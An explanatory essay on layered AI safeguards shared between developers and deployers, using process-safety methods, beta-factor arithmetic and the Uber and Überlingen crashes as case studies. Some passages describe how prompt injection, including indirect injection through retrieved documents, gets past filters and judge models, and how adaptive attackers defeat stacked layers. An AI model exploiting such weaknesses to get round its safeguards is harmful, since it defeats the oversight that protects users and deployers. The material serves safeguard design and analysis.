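# Keeping AI safety layers independent when developers and deployers each add their own controls

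## How protection layers add up, and what makes them fail together

Most commercial AI products have at least two organisations behind them. The developer trains an AI model and supplies it to others. The deployer builds that model into a product or service, or uses it in its own work. A deployer might be a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a ministry that uses AI to sort applications. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain that can contain several deployers, one after another or side by side, with nobody in charge of the whole. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act distinguishes the provider of the model (the developer), the provider of a system built on the model, and the deployer who uses that system. Here, "deployer" covers both the company that builds the system and the one that uses it.

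The developer and the deployer of an AI model each add safeguards. The developer may train the model to refuse requests for weapon designs and run a filter over its answers. A bank that deploys the model as a chatbot may tell it to discuss only banking and deny it access to customers' accounts. If one safeguard misses something, another may catch it. Engineers call this defence in depth, and nuclear stations and chemical plants have relied on it for decades. It helps only if the safeguards do not fail together and neither party switches off the other's.

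### The layers of an AI product

A protection layer is any safeguard meant to stop a dangerous event from causing harm. A typical AI product has about eight.

| Layer | How it works | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Makes the model itself decline or avoid harmful actions | Developer |
| Developer's filters | Separate programs that check inputs or outputs and can block them | Developer |
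| Misuse monitoring | Looks for patterns of abuse in customers' traffic, so that staff can warn or cut off an account | Developer |
| Usage terms | A contract that forbids certain uses | Developer writes them, deployer must keep them |
| Deployer's instructions | Standing text that sets the model's task and limits before the user's first message | Deployer |
| Deployer's filters | The same kind of program, fitted to the deployer's own business | Deployer |
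| Permissions | Limits on the files, accounts and tools the model can reach | Deployer |
| Human review | A person checks an output or approves an action before it takes effect | Deployer |

The right-hand column applies to a model that the developer runs on its own servers and rents out. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) points out that the model-level safeguards then belong to the deployer, and that further training can remove safe behaviour as well as add it. The developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply, so the deployer has none unless it builds its own.

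Layering protections is now normal practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes developers combining measures at training, at deployment and after release because every technique has known weaknesses. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of measures against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber misuse, adds two that users never see: removing dangerous material from the training data, and testing a model before release to decide how much protection it needs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level in 2025 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that further tests would find dangerous weapons-related abilities.

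### Layer-of-protection analysis

Many people recommend layers of protection, but far fewer say how much each layer reduces risk. Chemical engineers have a standard method for estimating this, called layer-of-protection analysis, which several companies had developed for their own plants by the 1990s. Participants at a 1997 conference on process safety agreed that the method needed a book, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) dates to 2001.

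The analysis takes one cause and one consequence at a time, as AIChE's *LOPA — A Valuable Risk-Reduction Tool* explains. In outline it runs like this:

1. Name the initiating event (whatever goes wrong first) and the harm it could lead to.
2. Estimate how many times a year the event happens.
3. List the layers that stand between the event and the harm, and strike out any that fail the tests described below.
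4. Give each remaining layer a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work at the moment the plant needs it.
5. Multiply the event frequency by all of those probabilities.
6. Compare the result with the frequency that the company will tolerate for harm of that severity. If the result is too high, add a layer or improve one.

For an event that happens f times a year, and layers with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the fifth step is:

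harm frequency = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the level controller on a tank fails once in ten years and the tank starts to overfill. An operator who hears an alarm fails to act one time in ten. An automatic shut-off valve fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in ten thousand years. If the company's limit is once in a hundred thousand years, it has to make overflows ten times rarer.

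These numbers are deliberately rough. AIChE describes estimates to the nearest order of magnitude, with conservative rules for making and combining them. Some analyses also account for the chance that an accident happens to harm no one. For example, a nitrogen leak in a small building can suffocate someone only if they are inside, so an analyst may multiply by the fraction of time the building is occupied. The AI counterpart would be the chance that a person who obtains dangerous instructions uses them, which is much harder to estimate than how often a building is occupied.

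An AI check's probability of failure on demand is its miss rate, the share of dangerous cases in a test set that it lets through. Darapaneni and colleagues multiply miss rates to estimate how often a prompt injection, an attack that uses text designed to override the model's instructions, would get through. They assume that the model resists 60% of attempts, an input filter catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. The miss rates are then 40%, 30% and 50%, and their product is 6%, compared with 40% for the model alone. These rates were chosen for illustration, not measured.

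### What a safeguard must do to count

The third step determines how reliable the final figure is. A safeguard can be included in the multiplication only if it is effective, independent and auditable, and Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns that mistakes in judging this are common. A safeguard may also qualify for one scenario but not another.

A layer is effective if it prevents the harm in question when it works as designed. Darapaneni and colleagues' calculation includes a layer that fails this test. In an indirect injection, the hostile text is in a document that the model retrieves, so an input filter that reads only the user's message can't detect it. On their assumed rates, 80% of such attacks succeed against the model alone, and 76% still succeed after the deployer adds the input filter. An output filter lowers the figure to 42%. A design change helps most. Having a separate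 model with no permissions read outside documents and pass on only a summary lowers the figure to 4.2%. The input filter should therefore hardly count as a layer against this attack, even if it works well against others.

Sakharov (2026) points out in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, that a reliable, independent barrier is worthless if it acts after the damage is irreversible. Misuse monitoring that flags an account the next morning can stop a campaign that takes weeks, but it can't stop an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself) from deleting a database in four seconds.

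A layer is independent if it works regardless of what started the event and whether other layers have failed. People often forget the first condition. If a user's dangerous request starts the event, safety training is a reasonable candidate for a layer. If the event starts with the model doing something harmful that nobody asked for, its safety training has already failed, and an analyst who then multiplies by the training's miss rate is wrongly counting it as a working safeguard.

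A layer is auditable if somebody can check that it is in place and working. AIChE's *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* observes that engineers at chemical plants usually settle the other two criteria during the analysis but often leave auditability until someone has to do the audit. Auditing is harder for AI deployers because they usually cannot see the decisions that went into the model, as *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes, although they are accountable once the product is in use. They have to rely on the provider's assurances instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one provider's published statement that "if one layer is compromised, others remain effective". The evaluators found no specific argument that the measures would suffice and gave the provider 10% on that criterion. A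 chemical engineer would have to show evidence for such a claim of independence before using it in the calculation.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure, in which one cause makes two or more layers fail, can remove almost all the benefit of having several layers. Dung and Mai (2025) give the two extremes in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, independently, they all fail together one time in ten billion. If all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection.

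In real systems, layers share some causes of failure but not all. Reliability engineers express this overlap as the beta factor, the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other layers. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the idea to Fleming and says it is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems.

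Take two layers with the same failure probability p. Of that probability, a part βp belongs to shared causes and the rest, (1−β)p, to causes that affect one layer only. Both layers fail if a shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail for its own reasons at the same moment. Adding the two gives:

joint failure ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

The sum is approximate because it slightly overcounts the occasions when both things happen at once. Sakharov gives a version that corrects for this. In the example that follows, the correction changes the answer by less than one request a year.

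Suppose a product receives 1,000 dangerous requests a year. The developer's safety training misses 10% of them and so does the deployer's filter.

| β | Through by a shared cause | Through by coincidence | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.1 | about 18 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 4.9 | about 35 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2.5 | about 53 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

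If somebody switches the filter off, 100 requests get through, as if the two layers had always failed together. That is also the only figure that holds without assuming the layers are independent, because a stack can never miss more than its best single layer does. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for layered AI safeguards, proves this bound first and multiplies the layers' miss rates only for independent layers. It calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact".

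With the same numbers, the filter misses 10% of all dangerous requests, but at β = 0.3 it misses 35% of those that have already got past the safety training. The second group is the one that matters. A supplier could report the 10% figure on a data sheet in good faith, because testing the filter alone cannot show the higher rate.

Three further consequences follow from the formula, and none of them is obvious from the product rule.

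- Better layers make shared causes matter more. If each layer misses only 1%, independence would give one failure in ten years. With β at 0.1 the figure is about one a year, eleven times as many. At a 10% miss rate the same β did not even double the total.
- More layers of the same kind buy little. A third layer takes the independent total from 10 to 1. If it shares the common cause, with β at 0.3, it takes 35 to 30.
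- A worse layer can be the better purchase. Replace the filter with one that misses 20% but shares nothing with the safety training, and the total is 20 instead of 35.

That last comparison explains why Dung and Mai want researchers to favour techniques that fail in unusual circumstances, often even over techniques that fail less. They looked at seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that these share many of the conditions that make them fail.

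*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* puts β at 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where components share their environment, design or maintenance. It uses 20% for a poorly separated system and 50% for a system under stress. A scoring method by Humphreys, which *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) adapts for nuclear plants, grades a system on eight factors. The worst grade on all eight gives a β of 30%, and the best gives about 0.1%. All these values come from hardware. Two AI layers built from similar models and training data are much more like equipment with a shared design than like two well-separated pumps, so it is probably sensible to start at the top of the range.

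### Four ways to lose independence

The simplest way for protection layers to fail together is through a shared component. In a physical plant, according to Sakharov, this is often a common sensor, power supply, communication network, piece of software or maintenance procedure. The collider's monitors watch different physical quantities, but they may all depend on the same equipment to dump the beam. Similarly, a deployer might buy a model and then pay for a judge model (a language model that decides whether another model's output is safe) as a separate safeguard, without realizing that it runs on the same developer's system. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that whatever fools the model may well fool the judge. The judge may also fail to respond because the developer's service is down, and the deployer's software may then let the output through by default.

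Safety layers that share no components can still fail on the same inputs. Decades ago, Knight and Leveson found that ordinary programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and expects the overlap to be worse among AI models of a single kind. For example, if an Indian customer types Telugu in Latin letters, an input filter and an output filter that cannot parse it will both let it pass, even if different firms wrote them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test in which every measurable pair of defences tended to miss the same attacks. Buying layers from different suppliers helps, but the size of the benefit has to be measured.

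Layers also stop being independent when one party controls both, even if they are technically unrelated. A company that misjudges a danger will carry that mistake into both its training and its filters, and a company in a hurry may relax both at the same time. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects to an arrangement in which the developer chooses the risk categories, sets the thresholds and then declares its own measures sufficient. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents within the law, therefore spreads its safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also calls for separate authority, as well as separate observations and models.

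*Regulating AI Agents* argues that some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are more reliably handled once, in the model, than by every downstream company building overlapping safeguards. That is a good argument for putting the strongest layer against those risks in the model. It becomes dangerous when deployers conclude that they can do without their own layers, because multiplying failure probabilities lowers the overall risk only when more than one layer covers the same failure.

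Finally, layers can conflict, and then somebody disables one. Two safeguards may issue opposite commands with no rule for which takes priority, but more often a safeguard gets in the way of work. Adding layers multiplies their miss rates together but roughly adds their false-alarm rates, since any single layer can block a harmless request. At the rates Darapaneni and colleagues assume, input and output filters together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. A service with a million legitimate requests a year would block 49,000 of them to catch some hundreds of dangerous ones, and all the complaints would be about the blocked legitimate requests. Sakharov similarly observes that frequent unnecessary shutdowns of accelerators can hide genuine faults.

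Even a short bypass (switching a layer off or overriding it) can do damage. If the deployer's filter in the earlier example is off for a tenth of the year, and the layers are otherwise perfectly independent, 9 requests get through while it is on and 10 while it is off. That total of 19 is slightly more than would get through with the filter on all year and a β of 0.1. Chemical plants have rules that require permission for a bypass and a compensating measure, meaning extra protection while the layer is down.

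### Guardrails, or a hierarchy of controls

Public debate uses the word "guardrails" for nearly everything in the table of layers. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used it in the title of its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a paper on AI guardrails, discusses whether the concept is too simple and how safety engineering could help make AI risk controls more specific. Safety engineers have two tools suited to this purpose: layers of protection and a hierarchy of controls.

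The hierarchy of controls used in workplace safety ranks measures by how little they depend on people behaving well. Removing the hazard ranks highest, followed by replacing it with something milder, technical barriers, rules and training, and finally the protective equipment that workers wear. For AI, the top level would include decisions such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data or never connecting an agent to the live database. Permissions and filters are technical barriers, and usage terms and the deployer's written instructions to the model are rules. People use "guardrail" for both a permission that ordinary software enforces and a written instruction to the model to be careful, so a buyer who hears the word cannot tell which is on offer.

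Some so-called guardrails amount to a model guarding itself, which is weak protection. They fail the test of independence because whatever confuses or corrupts the model also affects its self-restraint. The digital agency dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026) criticizes prompts in capital letters and the use of a second AI to validate the first. Neither enforces a hard stop, and in dxw's words "it's asking the AI to behave". That description seems too harsh for a second AI, since a judge model with different weaknesses does reduce the number of misses, as the arithmetic above shows, but it is about right for the model's own restraint. Safety training can still be the best layer a product has against a user's dangerous request, but the calculation cannot count it again as the model's supervisor.

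dxw gives the other side too: real guardrails are imperfect, people climb over balcony railings, and everyone understands the word anyway. True enough. But a motorway barrier does not depend on the driver's judgement, and several of the things that go by the name in AI depend entirely on the model's.

### Where the arithmetic stops

Using the beta factor or the product rule requires failure estimates, and those for AI are poor. A plant can estimate how often a type of relief valve sticks from long records of tests on similar valves, but an AI filter may have existed for only three months, and the model behind it may change next week. A miss rate measured on an English test set is also a poor guide to the miss rate in Hindi. Bengio and colleagues report important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, partly because companies build and release models too fast for anyone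 to evaluate the safeguards under realistic conditions.

The totals in the table are therefore useful for comparing designs but unreliable for predicting the number of incidents. Darapaneni and colleagues still call the arithmetic the right starting point because it shows which attacks face only one control and which face none. In their model, an attempt to retrieve a document the user has no right to see always gets past the AI model, the input filter and the output filter, and only access control on the document itself stops it. Designers can act on this finding without accurate miss rates.

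The harder limit is that attackers, unlike stuck valves, adapt and try again. Attackers given ten attempts at a prompt injection succeeded about half the time, according to developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, collected by Bengio and colleagues. If each attempt were independent of the others, a miss rate of under 7% per attempt would be enough to produce that result. The two independent layers in the earlier example have a joint miss rate of 1%, so an attacker with a hundred independent attempts would get through at least once 63% of the time. With β at 0.3, that rises to 97%.

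Attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each failure and share what works. They also look for inputs that defeat every layer at once, so the β a deployer measures on ordinary test cases is likely to be lower than the β it faces under attack.

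## The 2018 Uber crash: a car maker's emergency brake switched off

A product can also lose a safety layer without an attacker, when one company switches off another's. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90, which comes from the factory with an automatic emergency brake that can detect pedestrians. The brake was off because Volvo's collision systems disengaged whenever Uber's driving system took control.

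After a twenty-month investigation, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the probable cause was the inattention of the human operator, who was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing causes. In the terms used for AI products, Volvo was in the developer's position because it supplied a finished product with built-in protection, while Uber was the deployer and added its own driving system.

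### Two systems, one brake

Volvo's City Safety system gave the driver a forward collision warning about an obstacle and, if the driver did nothing, used automatic emergency braking to slow or stop the car. According to the NTSB, the system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph.

Uber's system did all the driving, but only on routes the company had already mapped. It used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. City Safety worked normally when the operator drove, but switched off automatically when she engaged Uber's system. Volvo had given Uber the access needed to arrange this, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The airbags and seat-belt tensioners stayed on.

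Volvo and Uber gave investigators two reasons why the systems could not run together.

- **Radar interference.** Both companies' radars used the same frequencies. A radar finds an object by timing the echo of its own signal, so one that picks up a neighbour's signal may misjudge where something is, or detect something that isn't there.
- **No priority rule.** The car's brake module could receive braking commands from both systems, but Volvo had not designed it to decide which to obey.

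Both problems were real, and leaving City Safety on without solving them could have created a common cause of failure, with each radar misleading the other. But the chosen solution switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking in the one mode where unfinished software drove and a person only watched. Switching it off broke no federal safety standard, because US rules did not require cars to have it.

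### The last six seconds

The timeline below, drawn from NTSB records, combines data from Uber's system, video of the operator, and a simulation Volvo ran later to estimate when City Safety would have acted.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Operator, and Volvo's system in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | |
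| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software assumes is static | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle | |
| 2.5 | Software predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane | Volvo's warning would have sounded |
| 1.5 | Unknown object is partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it | |
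| 1.4 | | Volvo's brake would have engaged |
| 1.2 | Bicycle is fully in the car's path; software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | |
| 1 | | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when the radar first detected Herzberg and 39 mph when it hit her. It had slowed only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

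Uber's sensors tracked her for 4.4 seconds before the software recognised an emergency. The delay came from how the software predicted movement. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The possible goals it assigned to pedestrians did not include crossing away from a crosswalk.

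Uber knew that people do cross there. Its operators trained for jaywalkers on a closed course with motorised dummies, and they told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers on the road. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber had prepared its human layer for a hazard that its software could not anticipate, so avoiding a jaywalker depended on the operator.

### Why Uber suppressed braking

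Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or changing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Engineers call this rate of change "jerk", and a low limit on it makes braking smooth.

When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. For one second it held back the planned braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but no alarm told her that it had begun. If the hazard remained, the software had two options:

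1. If braking within the limits would now avoid the collision, it braked up to the limits.
2. If not, it sounded an alarm and began a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

By definition, an emergency already needed more braking than the rules permitted, and after another second at 43 mph the car was nearly 19 metres closer. The system could therefore brake hard only if the danger had eased in the meantime, for example because a pedestrian had stepped back. If the pedestrian stayed in the car's path, the car slowed only gradually.

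Uber told the NTSB it was worried that software still in development would sometimes detect hazards that did not exist, causing the car to make violent manoeuvres for no reason. That was a reasonable worry. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The records do not show how many followed needless braking, but a car that stops without cause on a busy road is at risk of being hit from behind. In its final report, the NTSB also accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable in a developmental system. It objected to combining suppression with a system that would not brake to make a crash less severe, when so little other protection remained.

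The one-second suppression of braking probably made less difference to Herzberg than the late recognition did. With jerk limited to 5 metres per second cubed, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation, starting at 43 mph with 22 metres to go, suggests that the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph if the software had begun braking immediately, so removing the delay without changing the braking limits would have achieved little. With immediate braking and the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

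### The operator as the last emergency layer

With Volvo's emergency brake switched off and Uber's suppressed, it was up to the operator to stop for Herzberg. Uber intended this, and the NTSB describes the operator as the primary countermeasure in an emergency. She had to notice the danger unaided, because the only alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The operator could probably have responded in time if she had been watching the road. Investigators found that the street lighting was good enough, the view was clear, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. But the operator was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes.

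The operator's behaviour broke company rules, but lapses of attention are a predictable weakness in human monitoring. The NTSB cites research across several industries showing that people monitor automation badly and are worse at detecting its failures when those failures are rare. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Her probability of failure on demand therefore depended partly on the system she was supposed to back up, because she had less reason to expect trouble as Uber's software improved. An analyst who uses a fixed figure for human review of a mostly reliable AI system would overlook the same dependence.

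Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat beside them with a laptop, following the planned path and noting unusual events. Uber then fitted a tablet that simplified the note-taking and assigned both jobs to one person, which let the company run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

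The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator took away a layer of safety redundancy. A second person might have spotted the hazard, and would also have reminded the operator at the wheel of her duties. Working alone also increased her workload, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The Board considered the loss more serious because technical choices had already weakened the other layers.

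Every Uber car had an inward-facing camera that could show whether the operator was paying attention. Supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Operators were the safety layer Uber relied on most, and it had evidence that this layer was failing, but it did not use the recordings to measure how often.

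### What Volvo's brake would have done

Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety switched on. It varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle to make 20 versions of her path, and assumed that the driver did nothing. In 17 versions the car did not hit her, because it slowed down enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, a second and a half before the operator looked up.

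The supplier was testing its own product, using a model in which the sensors worked perfectly and Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also at the edge of City Safety's operating limits. It was doing 43.8 mph 1.5 seconds before impact, slightly above the stated limit of 43 mph, and slowing to under 10 mph would exceed the 28 mph reduction that the NTSB gives as the system's maximum for a pedestrian.

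Outside tests broadly support Volvo, though. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid an adult crossing its path at up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded only that City Safety might have prevented or mitigated the crash.

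These figures can be used for a rough layer-of-protection analysis. The initiating event is that Uber's software drives towards a pedestrian without recognising the danger in time. Uber's own emergency braking cannot count as a layer here, because it relied on the same perception software that failed. The remaining layers are the operator and, if it is switched on, Volvo's brake.

Suppose the operator fails 34% of the time, the share of the trip she spent looking down. Volvo's brake fails 15% of the time, counting the three low-speed impacts as failures. No measurement exists for a second operator, so assume they would catch half of what the first missed.

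| Layers in place | Collisions per 100 such events |
|---|---|
| One operator, Volvo's brake off (as in the crash) | 34 |
| Two operators, Volvo's brake off | 17 |
| One operator, Volvo's brake on | about 5 |
| Two operators, Volvo's brake on | about 2.5 |

Switching off Volvo's brake multiplies collisions by almost seven, whatever the operator's failure rate. Removing the second operator as well multiplies them by about thirteen in total. Even if the brake had missed half of all pedestrians on real roads at night, switching it off would still have doubled collisions.

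The 34% comes from one person on one trip. Looking down is also not quite the same as failing, because a driver may look up in time, or look ahead and still fail to see someone. Darkness could also have hindered both the operator and Volvo's camera, which would make the two layers less independent than assumed in the table. On the other hand, the multiplication leaves out Volvo's warning, which might have made the operator look up in time to brake.

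Uber's braking software did less than the Volvo emergency brake it replaced. It could brake at up to 0.71 g, while police tests showed that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. Unlike Volvo's system, it would not brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact. The NTSB faulted Uber for deactivating Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities". Uber also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one while Volvo's brake was off, even though the missing brake was a reason to keep both.

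### The repair

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had solved both of the conflicts that had kept Volvo's brake off, as the NTSB describes:

| Problem in March 2018 | Change by December 2018 |
|---|---|
| Radars on the same frequencies | Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency |
| No priority between braking commands | Uber and Volvo agreed which system prevails, depending on the circumstances |
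| Volvo's warning and brake off while Uber's system drove | Both stay on |
| One-second suppression of braking | Uber shortened it in stages, then removed it |
| No hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | The software brakes hard to reduce the impact |
| Jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed | Limit raised to 20 |

Uber also changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

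The incompatibility the companies had cited between the two systems came from a choice of radio frequency and a missing rule in the brake module. Nine months was enough to deal with both, along with everything else, and no scientific breakthrough was needed. A mid-air collision in 2002 had already shown the danger of conflicting commands without a clear priority rule.

There is stronger evidence that the repair was possible than that it works. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and the car that hit Herzberg had been going almost twice that fast. False alarms might return on faster, busier roads. Uber also ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it would have braked more than four seconds before impact. That is encouraging, but preventing a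 known accident is easier than preparing for the next one. The published accounts do not explain which system takes priority in which circumstances, so outsiders cannot check the rule.

Volvo could have acted earlier, since Uber needed its cooperation to switch City Safety off. It might have made that cooperation conditional on separate radar frequencies and an agreed priority rule, or on a substitute at least as capable as its own brake. The NTSB addressed its six recommendations to the federal road-safety regulator, the state of Arizona, the association of state vehicle authorities and Uber, but none to Volvo.

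### Aftermarket systems that disable factory braking

The same conflict exists in cars that private owners modify. The company comma.ai sells a device that plugs into an ordinary car and runs openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that steers within the lane and, on some models, controls speed. Openpilot is less ambitious than Uber's system because it needs an attentive driver, but it also adds one company's software to another company's car.

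According to openpilot's *Integration with Stock Features*, the software should generally preserve the car's other factory features, including automatic emergency braking. *Supported Cars*, comma.ai's table of 332 models as of July 2026, includes exceptions involving an experimental setting that lets openpilot control acceleration and braking.

- **Honda and Acura:** on 22 entries, including versions of the Accord, Civic and CR-V, the setting disables the whole factory collision-mitigation system, including automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning.
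- **Subaru:** a similar note applies to EyeSight, Subaru's camera-based safety system. The setting disables all its functions, including emergency braking, lane-departure warning and automatic braking in reverse.

An owner has to install a development version of openpilot and then turn the setting on, so plugging in the device does not by itself disable the factory brake. For many other models, the table lists openpilot's speed control with no such note, which suggests that added software and a factory brake can often work in the same car.

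In this documentation, the only warning to owners is in footnotes beneath the very long table. The footnotes are clear once found, and name the functions that will stop working. But an owner who reads only the general assurance would expect the factory brake to remain on, and comma.ai's *Safety* page, the obvious place to look, does not mention factory emergency braking. The footnotes also offer no substitute for the lost brake. Openpilot has its own collision warning and monitors the driver for distraction, but both rely on the driver to respond. It also limits how abruptly it can move the car, so that the driver has time to react. That makes sense for cruise control, but Uber's jerk limit showed how such a restriction can hinder emergency braking.

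Comma.ai is stricter about its own layers. People may publish modified versions of openpilot, but *Safety* forbids them to disable or weaken openpilot's driver monitoring or its checks on excessive steering and braking. If they do, the company bans them and their users from its servers. Volvo could have set a similar condition before it gave Uber access to City Safety.

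## The 2002 Überlingen collision: two safety systems giving opposite orders

Uber's test car had no rule for which of two braking commands should take priority, so the companies switched one braking system off. On the night of 1 July 2002, air traffic control and onboard collision-avoidance systems were both operating without a clear priority rule. A Tupolev Tu-154 airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at right angles at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. An air traffic controller ordered the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system commanded the crew to climb, and the same system on the Boeing commanded a descent. Both aircraft descended and collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

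Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, identified two immediate causes in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004): the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew contrary to their onboard system's instruction. The BFU also blamed the Swiss company that ran the control centre and international rules that were incomplete and partly contradictory.

### Two layers that looked independent

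Air traffic control is the first layer. Controllers follow aircraft on radar and keep them apart with radio instructions, normally minutes ahead.

The second layer is TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), a computer on each aircraft. It queries the transponders of other aircraft, which are radio devices that report altitude, and calculates when each aircraft will be closest. At cruising height, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before that moment. At about 35 seconds, it instructs them to climb or descend, which pilots in 2002 did by hand. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate their instructions so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

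TCAS needs no ground equipment and does not use the aircraft's navigation system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, also barred controllers from relying on TCAS by requiring them to treat aircraft with it exactly like aircraft without it. This was sensible because a controller who counts on a backup may become less careful.

But both layers took altitudes from the transponders, which worked properly that night. Both could also act only through the pilots, who cannot climb and descend at once. A chemical plant would have the same weakness if one alarm opened a valve and a separate alarm closed the same valve.

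### The last minute

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins ordering a fast descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent and the captain complies |
| 33 | Copilot points out the climb command; the instructor in charge answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
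| 29 | Controller repeats his order and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent and the captain complies |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb; the copilot points this out too | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The BFU believes the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already ordered a descent. Without a clear rule, the crew followed the command that came first. The copilot, who was sitting behind the pilots with no official role on this flight, questioned the descent, but the controller's second order ended the discussion.

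Either layer would have been enough on its own:

| Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descends, as the controller ordered | Stays level | No collision, in the BFU's judgement |
| Climbs, as TCAS commanded | Descends, as TCAS commanded | Safe separation, in simulations by the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol |
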